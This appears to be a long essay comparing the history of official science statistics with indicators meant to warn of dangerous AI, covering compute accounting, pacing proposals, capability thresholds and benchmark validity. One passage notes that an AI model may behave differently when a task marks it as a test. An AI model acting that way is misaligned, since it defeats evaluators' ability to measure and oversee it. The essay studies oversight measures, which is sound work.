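# What the History of Science Statistics Teaches About Early-Warning Indicators for Dangerous AI

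## Background: how states came to measure science, and what is measured about AI

Governments use figures called science and technology indicators to judge how much research a country does and what comes of it. These cover money spent on research and development (R&D), researchers employed, patents, scientific papers and new products. Most rich countries have collected at least some of them on a common plan since the 1960s. AI indicators are newer and cover the computing power behind AI systems, how those systems score on tests, the people who build them and the accidents they cause. Some policymakers and researchers want to use AI indicators to give warning before an AI system can do serious harm, a purpose research statistics rarely had.

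Historians know from the long record of science statistics who designed them, what the designers left out, how firms and universities responded, and what ministers did with the results. Nobody has a comparable record for AI yet, so anyone designing AI indicators has reason to study this one, provided the two fields are similar enough for its lessons to apply.

### Scientists count scientists

Much of this history comes from Benoît Godin of the Institut national de la recherche scientifique in Montreal, who worked through the archives of the agencies involved and interviewed many of the people who had run the surveys. His *Taking Statistics (More) Seriously* divides the history into three overlapping stages by who did the counting: scientists from 1869 to about 1930, national governments from 1920 to about 1970, and international organisations from 1960 on. Godin also sharply criticises the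 statistics, which he thinks serve an economic doctrine, so his dates and documents deserve more trust than his judgments about people's motives.

The measurement of science began with Francis Galton, a Victorian statistician and the founder of eugenics, who believed that civilisation rests on a small class of eminent men and worried that Britain was producing too few of them. Godin (2008), in *The culture of numbers*, describes how Galton listed 180 British "men of science" in 1874, out of perhaps 300 in the whole country, and studied their families. The men had 4.7 living children on average, while the families they grew up in averaged 6.3. Galton took the gap as a sign that families who "work hard with the brain" were dying out.

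This was already a kind of early-warning indicator, since it used a current count of children as a proxy for a future shortage of talent. But it was a poor one, even setting aside Galton's views on heredity, because the comparison was biased. Couples with more children had more chances of producing a man on the list, and childless couples had none, so the parents' families would have looked large even if birth rates had never changed.

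James McKeen Cattell, an American psychologist who had studied with Galton and owned the journal *Science*, compiled a directory called *American Men of Science*. The first edition, compiled from 1902 to 1906, had about 4,000 entries, and by 1944 there were more than 34,000. Cattell ranked the leading scientists and their universities, but the simple count mattered as much to his argument. Some parts of the United States produced a hundred times as many scientists as others. Cattell thought this gap was far too large for heredity to explain, and attributed it to wealth, institutions and opportunity. Galton had used much the same kind of count as evidence of a failing race, but Cattell used his to press for better salaries and more fellowships.

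### Governments count money

The US National Research Council, an advisory body that grew out of the scientific mobilisation of the First World War, published directories of American research from 1920. Its first list of industrial laboratories had about 300 entries and no definition of research. The compilers applied what they called a "liberal interpretation" and left firms to decide what counted. *What is Science?* (Godin, 2007) gives two reasons why official counting started in the United States: industrial laboratories needed managing, and the government wanted to know which scientists it could call on in a war. Canada's first survey, in 1939, was also used to find possible military contractors. At this point officials wanted a register of who did what and where, and totals came later.

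Congress set up the National Science Foundation (NSF) in 1950 to fund basic research. The Bureau of the Budget distrusted the idea. Its director, Harold Smith, had said that the report that led to the foundation, *Science: The Endless Frontier*, should have been called *Science: The Endless Expenditure*. In return for the foundation's autonomy, the bureau wanted regular evaluations of the money spent. The law gave the NSF the task of collecting data on the country's scientific resources, so the agency funded much of the research it measured.

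Existing figures differed widely. R. N. Anthony of Harvard Business School found that differences in bookkeeping alone could change the figures for industrial research by up to 20 per cent. The NSF resolved these differences by running the surveys itself and imposing its own definitions, many of which it took from Anthony. In 1956 it published its first national total, $5.4 billion for 1953 (Godin, 2009, *The Making of Science, Technology and Innovation Policy*).

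This made the statistics more orderly but less detailed. The register of 1920 had named individual laboratories, whereas the later statistics combined them into totals for industry, government, universities and non-profits. Firms' answers are confidential, and according to Godin it is now virtually impossible to get a complete list of the research institutions in a given country, or even to find out how many there are.

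### The OECD and its manuals

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich market economies, turned American practice into an international standard. It hired the British economist Christopher Freeman, who visited the main countries that had their own surveys and wrote guidelines that drew heavily on the NSF's work. The OECD says experts agreed on a common approach in Frascati, Italy, in 1962. Godin says member countries adopted the text there in 1963, which is the usual date given for the Frascati Manual. The manual sets out definitions, classifications and survey methods for measuring the money and staff that go into R&D. Its best-known measure is gross domestic expenditure on R&D (GERD), the sum of what the four sectors spend.

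No member country resisted the OECD's manual, which is unusual for a standard (the French metre met much more resistance abroad). Godin attributes this largely to circumstances. Most countries had no figures of their own to defend, while the Americans, Canadians and British recognised their own methods in the text. A proposal from an international body also looked neutral, although American influence on it was overwhelming. The OECD also moved slowly. It circulated the manual internally, had many countries test it in 1963 and 1964, revised it, and asked governments to report in the common format alongside their national one.

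For decades the manual dealt almost entirely with what goes into research. The idea of setting several different measures side by side came from the OECD too, as Godin (2003), in *The emergence of S&T indicators*, shows, and the NSF published the first full volume of such indicators in 1973. Yet in 1978 the OECD secretariat proposed to stick to spending and staff, because it wanted to get data out faster. A Canadian delegate's plan to widen the manual to results failed as premature. The 1981 edition did gain an appendix on results, with the defence that problems in these data were no reason to reject them, as no other data on output existed. Separate manuals followed, which statisticians call the Frascati family:

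| First edition | Manual | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Frascati Manual | R&D spending and staff |
| 1990 | Technological balance of payments manual | Payments between countries for technology |
| 1992 | Oslo Manual | Innovation in firms |
| 1994 | Patent manual | Patents as a sign of inventive activity |
| 1995 | Canberra Manual | People with scientific and technical skills |

A manual's definition of its subject can change between editions. The OECD's *Introduction to innovation statistics and the Oslo Manual* (2018) says that the first Oslo Manual covered only technological innovation in manufacturing. The 1997 edition added some services, and the 2005 edition added marketing and organisational changes. The 2018 edition sorts all innovations in firms into new products and new business processes. A rise in measured innovation between 1995 and 2010 could therefore come partly from the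 broader definition.

In 1994 an OECD directorate wrote that outsiders would notice the loss of its statistics sooner than the loss of anything else the organisation did. Godin (2010) calls this claim self-congratulatory in *The culture of numbers*, but he also takes it as a sign that measuring science had become an industry.

### Statistics, indicators and proxies

A statistic is a number obtained by counting or measuring, and an indicator is a statistic used as a sign of something else. Gunnar Westholm, a former OECD official, illustrated the difference when training statisticians in Central Asia. In 2007 France spent €39.5 billion on R&D and Iceland spent 35.1 billion krónur, but those figures alone don't show which country made the greater effort. In dollars of equal purchasing power, France spent about $43.4 billion and Iceland about $305 million. Relative to the size of its economy,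 however, Iceland spent more, at 2.75 per cent compared with 2.08 per cent for France. *From R&D statistics to S&T Indicators* (Westholm, 2013) describes how statisticians build an indicator by combining figures with one question in mind, and adds that an indicator can also serve as an early warning.

To build an indicator, a statistician starts with a concept (science, say), picks a dimension of it (the resources that go in) and then chooses something countable (R&D spending). Godin (1996), in *The State of Science and Technology Indicators in the OECD Countries*, sets two tests for the result, which are whether the figure properly measures the concept and whether it gives consistent results. The first property is usually called construct validity. An indicator can be perfectly consistent and still lack validity, like a thermometer that gives consistent readings but is in the wrong room.

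A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of one they cannot measure directly. Patents are an imperfect proxy for invention, because firms keep some inventions secret and cannot patent others. A leading indicator changes before the outcome of interest does. For example, enrolment in doctoral programmes changes some years before the supply of researchers. Any warning system needs leading indicators. A figure can be a statistic, an indicator, a proxy and a leading indicator at once, depending on what people use it for.

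Official statisticians sort their indicators into inputs, which go into research activities, and outputs, which come out of them. Godin (2007), in *Science, accounting and statistics*, traces this vocabulary to economists' production function, an equation that relates what an economy produces to the labour and capital it uses. Later versions of the scheme add impacts, or effects on the world. The OECD's *Use of innovation data for statistical indicators and analysis* (2018) defines an impact as the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. Statisticians have to infer impacts because nobody can observe what would have happened.

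Suppose a government funds research on batteries. Grants and chemists' salaries are the input, and experiments are the activity. The output is papers, patents and perhaps a better battery. The impact is any fall in the price of electric cars that would not have happened without the programme. For an AI system, the input is chips, electricity and engineers' time, and the activity is training and experiments. The output is a model with certain abilities. The impact might be a wave of computer network break-ins that would not have happened without that model.

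Anyone using this scheme for early warning hopes that changes in the inputs will predict the impacts. The NSF was wary of that inference in 1961, writing that too little was known to attribute any particular rise in national product to a given amount of R&D. Official scoreboards still went on to show research figures next to productivity figures, leaving readers to infer the connection.

### Who measures AI, and what

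Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI system that could cause or enable severe harm, such as carrying out advanced cyberattacks or doing AI research largely unaided. Two common measures are training compute and benchmark scores. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring models.

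Epoch AI, an independent non-profit institute founded in 2021, is the main public source on inputs. Its database covers more than 3,200 machine-learning systems going back to 1950, with training compute, cost and hardware where it can find or estimate them. Epoch AI also tracks chip sales and data centres, and its *Impact Report 2025* describes the construction of large data centres as an early and concrete signal of how fast the capacity to develop AI is growing. The choice of unit matters here much as it did for France and Iceland. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the number of TPUs (AI chips that Google designs) shipped by Broadcom rose by about 65 per cent between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their total computing power doubled because the newer chips are faster.

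Epoch AI also publishes figures closer to outputs. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score. *Data Insights* reported in December 2026 that American adults correctly identified images from recent AI models only 54 per cent of the time, close to chance, compared with about 71 per cent for images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney. This output measure has a fairly obvious link to the harm of deception, but it doesn't show how often people are actually deceived.

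METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) studies what AI systems can do on their own. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the current estimates and cautions that METR lacks the capacity to measure every release. The tasks come mostly from software engineering and research. At the end of January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks. Within weeks, METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) described even that set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models passed so much of it that it could hardly distinguish between them.

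The UK government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models for abilities such as hacking and helping with biological or chemical weapons, and checks how well their safeguards hold. Stanford University's AI Index compiles other people's figures each year on papers, investment, test scores, incidents and laws, and is probably the nearest thing AI has to the NSF's old indicator volumes. The OECD, which still maintains the Frascati Manual, logs AI incidents from press reports and rates AI abilities against human ones. Developers also test their own models and publish some of the results in documents called system cards.

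AI measurement seems to be in all of Godin's stages at once. Specialists do much of the counting, as in Cattell's day, and governments and the OECD have joined in. The unit is still often a named model from a named company, which makes Epoch AI's database more like the directory of 1920 than like GERD. The field lacks common definitions, and even one index can yield two readings. According to Globaia's summary of a November 2026 METR assessment of Anthropic, the company uses its own version of the Epoch index, and METR's figure for progress on it was higher than the company's published one, mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models.

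### The argument from analogy

The case for learning from the older field runs like this:

1. Nobody can directly observe what either field is after, a country's capacity for research in one case and an AI system's capacity for harm in the other. Both therefore work through proxies.
2. In both fields the organisations under measurement have a stake in the figures and some power over them.
3. So AI indicators will probably suffer distortions like those of science statistics, and similar remedies will probably help.

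Most people in either field would accept the claim about proxies. Godin says that most innovation indicators are proxies. AI testing is arguably more direct, because a tester who watches a model break into a test network has seen the capability. But the tester must still infer whether the model could break into the network of a hospital or a power company while defenders are at work. METR lists how benchmark success translates into real-world effects among its research topics.

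The OECD, which writes the survey rules, accepts that indicators can influence how businesses behave, including how managers respond to surveys, though it does not estimate the size of the effect. AI developers have at least as much at stake in the figures, since a high score helps to sell a model and a finding of danger could delay its release. They also hold much of the evidence. In the assessment just mentioned, according to Globaia, Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers.

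The conclusion is less secure, because it assumes that proxies and stakes caused the old distortions. Godin thinks science statistics have gaps chiefly because the agencies cared about economic growth and measured little else. If he is right, some of the old failures came from the agencies' priorities, and AI safety bodies, whose priorities are quite different, may overlook other things.

The fields also differ in at least four ways, one of which is speed. Statisticians have revised the Frascati Manual six times in about half a century, and the NSF took until 1956 to publish its total for 1953. METR published its first time-horizon suite in March 2025, and AI models had nearly saturated its replacement by the following February.

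Canada's 1993 innovation survey sampled 5,729 business units, so one careless or dishonest answer hardly affected the results. Only a handful of companies build frontier AI models, so a single false report could badly distort the results. But inspectors could also visit every company, which would be impossible in an R&D survey.

Science statistics describe totals and averages, for which an error of a few per cent is tolerable, so a survey that covers 95 per cent of research spending is very good. People who worry about dangerous AI want to catch a rare disaster, perhaps one that has never happened before, and a scheme that monitors 95 per cent of frontier models may still miss the model that causes it.

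The last difference has no real precedent in the old statistics. A manager can slant the answers on an R&D survey, but counting the money does not change the amount. An AI model, however, takes the test as its input, and it may behave differently than in ordinary use if something in the task marks it as a test. The score is then wrong even if everyone involved has been honest.

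## Spending and computing power: what is counted and what it stands for

R&D spending became the headline figure of science statistics in the 1960s, and training compute has a similar role in AI. Both measure effort, so anyone using them as a warning has to decide which effort to count and then estimate what it will produce. R&D statisticians have struggled with the first step for sixty years, and people who want to monitor AI companies encountered the same problem in 2026.

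### Where research stops

The OECD's *Glossary, Annexes and Complementary Material* defines R&D as "creative and systematic work" done to add to the stock of knowledge and to devise new applications of it. That definition would include much ordinary work, so the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* adds five criteria. The work must be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible, meaning that others could use or repeat the result.

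The manual's standard example of routine work is an autopsy that a pathologist performs to find the cause of death, which counts as practising medicine. The same procedure counts as R&D if the pathologist is studying a group of deaths to learn the side effects of a cancer treatment.

More money depends on the boundary between R&D and production, because companies spend so much close to it. *Defining Experimental Development* (2019) warns against confusing experimental development, which is R&D, with product development, which runs from the first idea to the sale. For example, engineers who test whether a technology will work in a new car are doing R&D, because they may find that it won't. Once they have their answers, planning the factory and getting the line to run smoothly count as production, however skilled the work is.

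In universities, one salary pays for both teaching and research. Statisticians usually split it using an estimate of how staff spend their time. If they raise the estimated research share from 30 to 40 per cent, measured research spending on those salaries rises by a third, even if the research itself hasn't changed.

These criteria are easy to apply to some of an AI company's work. Trying out a new training method is R&D, and answering customers' questions is production. The big training run at the end of a research programme is harder to classify. If the engineers follow a recipe that already worked on smaller models, the run looks like production. But if nobody knows what the finished model will be able to do, the outcome is uncertain in the manual's sense. Running a standard set of safety tests on a finished model is probably routine testing, which doesn't count as R&D however important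 the tests are.

### How a country adds up its research

Statisticians calculate GERD by adding up several different kinds of measurement. Statistics Canada takes business spending from an annual survey of industry and runs separate surveys of non-profit organisations and provincial research organisations. Quebec's government surveys its own research and sends Statistics Canada the results. The agency uses a model to estimate spending by universities and colleges.

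The parts also differ in age. In November 2025, Statistics Canada (2025) published final data for 2023, preliminary data for 2024 and "intentions" for 2025, so the newest point on the graph was partly based on plans.

A survey can only reach firms that the statisticians know about. According to *Data quality, concepts and methodology*, Statistics Canada prepared for its 2013 survey of business by looking for firms that government departments had named as R&D contractors, that other firms had reported, or that appeared in newspapers, journals and directories. It ended with a population of 17,235 enterprises in 55 industry groups, then applied spending thresholds to reduce the number that had to report.

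A search like this can easily miss small firms, such as a company of six people that takes no government contracts and never gets into the newspapers. The UK raised its figures for business R&D sharply in 2022, largely because its survey had missed small firms. Canada had tried to solve the problem with tax records. According to Research Money's *Statscan's collection of business R&D now includes social sciences and humanities*, the tax agency began supplying data on smaller performers in 1997, which spared them a questionnaire but made the statistics much slower to appear. Until a later survey ended the practice, the figures for those firms also depended on claims for a research tax credit, which gave firms a reason to describe their work as research.

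Statistics Canada estimates that its figures are accurate to within 5 to 15 per cent, depending on the sector. It warns that the data behind an indicator "may be accurate enough to answer one question but not another". For example, a survey that misses 10 per cent of research every year will still give about the right growth rate, because the missing share is constant, but any comparison with a country whose survey misses 2 per cent will be wrong.

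The definitions have also changed. Until 1985 Canada's GERD covered only the natural sciences and engineering, and the business survey left out the social sciences and humanities for much longer. In an article on how statisticians have defined what they measure, Godin concludes that the OECD's manuals "did not stabilize the definitions" or the statistics based on them. The first Frascati Manual did not define research. The 1970 edition defined it in terms of "scientific and technical knowledge", and the current edition's definition includes knowledge of humankind, culture and society.

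The OECD wrote in 2015 that its definitions were essentially unchanged from earlier editions. This claim and Godin's account can both be right, because the wording of the core definition has changed only slightly since 1970, while statisticians have kept changing what they count under it. Godin's evidence is also much stronger for innovation, which the OECD has redefined several times, than for R&D. Stable wording has probably done less to keep the statistics consistent than the OECD hoped.

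### How AI developers might account for their compute

In autumn 2026 several groups were looking for ways to "pace" frontier AI, meaning to slow it down on purpose. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposed in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that AI companies regularly report what they use their computing power for and that an outside auditor check the reports. Lifland argues that nobody can check a limit on AI research without knowing what the chips are doing, and that this holds even for limits that don't mention compute, such as a delay before a company uses a new model internally.

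A week later Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out how the accounting would work:

1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips, with the hours it took, the type of chip and the person or account that ran it. For research jobs it also logs the code and the data.
2. It converts the hours into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, and adds them up.
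3. AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs into "capabilities" work, which helps to make AI more capable, and everything else. The company also estimates how much of its compute stood idle.
4. It publishes the split, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, its conversion ratios and an estimate of the error.
5. A third party audits the result.

Dean and Larsen illustrate the outcome with an invented company:

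| Use of compute | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the output later feeds into training | 2% |
| Checking customers' use for misuse | 4% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

This is much more detailed accounting than any national R&D survey attempts. Statistics Canada sends firms a questionnaire once a year, while the proposed database would have a line for each job. Dean and Larsen also want the company to describe perhaps 30 of its non-capabilities projects, which it would pick at random in proportion to the compute they use. Readers could then judge whether the sorting was sensible. Users of R&D statistics have never been able to do that, because firms' answers are confidential.

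The measured split of compute between safety and capabilities research depends on how different chips are converted into a common unit. Suppose a company spends 1,000 hours on old chips for safety research and 1,000 hours on new chips for capabilities research. If one new chip counts as two old ones, safety gets a third of the compute. If it counts as four, safety gets a fifth. No single ratio is correct, because chips differ in what they do well. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that even a FLOP is becoming an inconsistent unit. For example, an accelerator from the company FuriosaAI uses a different basic operation from an ordinary graphics chip and does more computation for each unit of data. Economists face the same problem when they convert R&D spending between currencies, and they handle it by publishing their purchasing power parities. Publishing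 the chip ratios would handle it for compute.

### What counts as capabilities work

The weak point is deciding which computing jobs count as capabilities work, and Dean and Larsen acknowledge that "it's hard to give a crisp definition of this". They include anything with a positive effect on capabilities, even safety research that happens to make models better at other things. They add that the exact wording matters little as long as a company can't get large capability gains from compute it reports as something else.

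The capabilities boundary is harder to draw than the Frascati boundary, which has troubled R&D statisticians since 1963. The Frascati boundary mostly depends on features of the work that a reviewer can judge from a project plan, such as whether it is novel and whether its outcome is uncertain. The capabilities boundary depends on what the work will lead to, which may become clear only later. For instance, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful, and a reviewer would have to guess how much more useful.

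Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that the boundary of capabilities work is too fuzzy for a perfect measure. They want a definition under which reasonable experts would mostly agree on how to sort a given activity, and limiting the activities classed as capabilities work would slow AI progress substantially. They note that simply counting everything an AI company does would meet both tests, but reject this because it would leave no room for safety research or for serving the public. They would still rather count some harmless work as capabilities work than miss some capabilities work. They also wouldn't worry about activities that use very little compute.

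That last choice is sensible if the aim is to slow progress. It is less sensible for a warning system, because an idea that takes almost no compute to test can still matter a lot once a company applies it to a large model.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a cruder solution. One way to enforce a temporary pause would be for governments to require companies to use all their compute for inference, which means running finished models. Inspectors would then only have to distinguish research from inference, which is fairly easy, not one kind of research from another. But safety research would stop too.

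Dean and Larsen think extra auditing measures could hold the error in the accounts to about 6 per cent, even if companies had strong reasons to misreport. Statistics Canada would accept that in most sectors, but the proposed use requires more accuracy. On the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean estimate that capping capabilities research at 15 per cent of compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (a runaway speed-up once AI does most AI research) by about a year. An error of 6 percentage points would be a large part of that cap. Dean and Larsen write that they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the plan, which nobody had yet tried in full.

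### Anthropic's figures

One company has published a small part of such an account. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presented three measures, including how the company divides its compute. A Korean summary, Park (2026), *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, gives the results for the week of 13 to 20 July. Safety research took 6 per cent of Anthropic's AI R&D compute. It took 12 per cent of the compute for R&D led by Claude, the company's own AI model, so safety's share of the remaining R&D compute was below 6 per cent.

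Anthropic's 6 per cent is a share of R&D compute, not of all compute. Safety research's share of all compute is smaller, because the company also uses chips to serve customers. In Dean and Larsen's invented company, non-capabilities research gets 4 per cent of all compute. That is 5.9 per cent of R&D compute (4 out of 68), practically the same as Anthropic's share. The match may be an accident, since Anthropic's "safety research" could include projects that Dean and Larsen would classify as capabilities research.

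A share measured over a single week can also swing with the timing of large training runs. If a company uses 6 out of 100 units of research compute for safety, and then starts a training run that takes another 50, safety's share falls from 6 to 4 per cent although no safety project has lost any compute. An annual figure like GERD smooths out such swings.

Park says that for outsiders to check the figure, Anthropic would have to publish its category definitions along with the numbers, and someone would have to re-sort a random sample of the jobs. Until then, the 6 per cent is about as informative as an entry in the American directory of 1920, when each firm decided for itself what counted as research. It is still much better than nothing, and other developers could publish their own equivalents. Anthropic expects its numbers to change if companies agree to coordinate on pacing.

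### What a unit of compute buys

An allocation account covers a whole company, whereas training compute belongs to a single model. Like R&D spending, both measure what goes into research rather than what comes out of it. Godin traces the official interest in R&D spending to two administrative needs: controlling public expenses and deciding how much to invest. A ministry can do both without knowing what the research will discover, but anyone who wants warning of a dangerous capability needs to know that.

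Training a language model takes roughly

C = 6ND

operations, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data. The 6 comes from the arithmetic. For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations while the training software works out how to adjust the model. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for those N is the fraction in use.

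An outsider who knows N and D can do this sum in a minute, but the leading companies mostly keep both numbers secret. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, argues that companies already know the training compute of their models and could publish it right away. Doing so must take less effort than most other transparency measures under discussion.

The formula covers pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, a collaboration with writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, reports that pre-training made up 90 to 99 per cent of all training compute when officials drafted the EU's AI Act. Developers now rely much more on later stages, such as training a model to reason, and on data that other models generate. So compute counts also have a boundary problem,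 because if a large model generates the data used to train a small one, somebody has to decide whether to include the compute used to generate it in the small model's total.

A bigger difficulty is that the same amount of compute achieves more each year. For example, Heim and Pilz report in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that training an image classifier to recognise 93 per cent of a standard set of pictures cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. Part of that fall came from cheaper chips, and the rest came from better algorithms, which reach the same result with fewer operations. Researchers call this second gain algorithmic efficiency.

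Effective compute tries to correct for gains in efficiency by multiplying the physical number of operations by the gain since a base date. If efficiency triples every year, a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train can be matched two years later with 10^25 ÷ 9, or about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer who still uses 10^25 FLOP gets what would have required 9 × 10^25 FLOP at the start.

Tripling is a convenient middle figure, and the true rate is quite uncertain. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given performance in language models had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Over two years that range becomes wide:

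| Compute needed halves every | Gain per year | What took 10^25 FLOP takes, two years later |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 3.6 × 10^23 |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 3.0 × 10^24 |

The highest estimate of effective compute is more than eight times the lowest. R&D statisticians who worry about a 15 per cent error would find this range alarming, and it makes effective compute a poor basis for any precise threshold. Physical compute is much easier to count, but using it alone amounts to assuming that efficiency never improves, which is wrong.

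The rate has probably risen since 2023, too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&amp;D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, starts from METR's estimate that Anthropic's AI research has sped up over the past year and that AI itself accounts for 80 per cent of the speed-up. Tadepalli thinks the share is under half. A company whose researchers become more productive will want more chips to test their ideas, and the extra chips deserve part of the credit. The calculation uses a simple model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

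(labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45.

Doubling labour alone, whether human or AI, raises the pace by about 46 per cent, and doubling both labour and compute doubles it. The exponents are rough guesses, and Tadepalli says the main result doesn't depend on this exact equation. If the general picture is right, the compute a company uses for research this year helps to determine how effective a unit of training compute will be next year. That is a good reason to want figures on how companies allocate their compute, as well as training totals.

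Compute also matters after training. Running a model takes roughly 2N operations per token, because its parameters aren't being adjusted. A model with 100 billion parameters that writes a 10,000-token answer uses about 2 × 10^15 FLOP. A thousand attempts use 2 × 10^18 FLOP, a five-millionth of a 10^25 FLOP training run. *Beyond Compute* notes that a thousand attempts may solve a problem that one attempt doesn't, yet the training figure stays the same. Additions such as teaching a finished model to use a web browser can also make it more capable without changing that figure.

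### How good a proxy compute is

The reasons for tracking compute are mostly practical. A developer has to obtain chips before it can train a model, so compute can be measured before the capability exists. Large data centres are hard to hide, and only a few companies can afford them. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". Other inputs are harder to verify, because outsiders cannot count good ideas and a researcher's daily work leaves much less evidence than a data centre does.

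Outsiders can already make useful estimates of computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives figures for how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and serving customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) stresses that use differs from ownership, because some developers rent most of their chips from cloud companies. An analyst who counted only developers' own data centers would get badly wrong figures for some of the biggest users.

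Spending figures show the same trend but combine several things. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that pays for serving customers, and a dollar buys more computing each year, so the total is a poor measure of any model's size.

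Even a large lead in compute may be a poor guide to who will have a dangerous capability, or when. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American lead over China in total AI compute at about nine to one. The gap between individual companies can be larger. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* puts Anthropic's spending on compute in a single year at more than ten times that of the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Anthropic's spending has been growing at a rate of about tenfold every 20 months. If capability simply followed spending, Zhipu should be at least 20 months behind Anthropic.

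Spending is a poor predictor of when developers will reach a given capability, at least in hacking. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, which Zhipu releases under the name Z.ai, matched the scores of the best closed models from six or seven months earlier on an index of cyber capabilities. A forecast based on spending would have had a downloadable model reaching that level about a year later than one did. The spending comparison is rough, because Anthropic's spending total includes the cost of serving customers, and a test score isn't the same as a successful attack. Smaller developers can also learn from the outputs of stronger models, so they don't have to pay for every discovery themselves.

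AI compute is also less concentrated than it looks. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used about 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. Much of the rest presumably runs tasks such as recommending videos, and no one else was training frontier models. Still, a scheme that inspects only the leading developers would probably miss most of the chips.

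Hooker (2024) raises the more basic objection that there may be no amount of compute at which a model's risk changes in kind, and therefore considers compute thresholds in law short-sighted and likely to fail. The objection is strongest for narrow systems. *Beyond Compute* observes that tools for biological design such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, use far less computing power than advanced language models. A threshold high enough to exclude ordinary chatbots would exclude these tools too, though some of them may be more useful to someone designing a pathogen.

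Supporters of compute thresholds mostly claim less for them than Hooker's argument suggests. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats compute as a first filter that picks out models for closer testing, with decisions about safeguards based on the test results. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the big AI developers set up, says in its *Issue Brief* that it would prefer thresholds based directly on capabilities, but accepts compute as a useful proxy until those mature. This seems the right use for compute. A filter can flag many harmless models and still be useful, since a regulator who tests ten models to find one dangerous one has wasted little effort. But it must not miss the dangerous one, and compute works best as a filter for large general-purpose models and worst for small specialised ones.

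Even for general-purpose models, the right compute threshold depends on which developers it is meant to catch. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Pilz, Heim and Brown, separates two effects of rising efficiency: more groups can afford a given level of performance, and every group, including the richest, gets more performance for its money. The biggest spenders will therefore usually reach a new dangerous capability first, and a threshold of 10^25 FLOP might well catch them. If efficiency triples every year, a smaller group could reach the same capability two years later with a ninth of the compute, well below the threshold. Lowering the threshold ninefold would catch that group, but also a great many harmless models.

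## Patents, papers and benchmark scores: measuring results

Compute can help a regulator choose which models to test, but someone still has to find out what those models can do. Similarly, once science statisticians had counted research spending, they still had to measure its results, and they mainly used patents and scientific papers. AI researchers mostly use benchmark scores. All of these are easy to count, but their value is hard to judge.

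Construct validity is whether a measure captures the thing it is named after. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) treats it as a property of the quantity a statistician sets out to estimate, separate from the accuracy of the estimate. Collecting more data of the same kind won't fix a measure that lacks construct validity.

### What a patent count leaves out

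The economist Zvi Griliches reviewed the evidence on patents in *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators* (1990) and saw two main difficulties: many inventions never become patents, and patents differ enormously in value.

Suppose inventors come up with N inventions in a year and patent a share s of them. The patent count is then

P = s × N.

If the share of inventions that are patented rises from 40 to 50 per cent, the patent count goes up by a quarter even though nobody has invented anything more. Economists call this share the propensity to patent, and it varies a lot between industries. A drug company has strong reasons to patent a new medicine, because a rival who knows the formula can copy it cheaply. A firm with a better way of running its furnaces may prefer to keep it secret, since its rivals can't see inside the factory. Patent counts will therefore make a country with many drug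 companies look more inventive than one with many steelmakers.

The relation between patents and inventions also changes over time. Griliches traced a 1970s fall in the number of patents granted in the United States, which looked like a slump in invention, to tight budgets at the Patent Office. Patents per dollar of R&D had been falling for much longer. Griliches argued that the meaning of a patent count had changed, and did not think research had become less productive.

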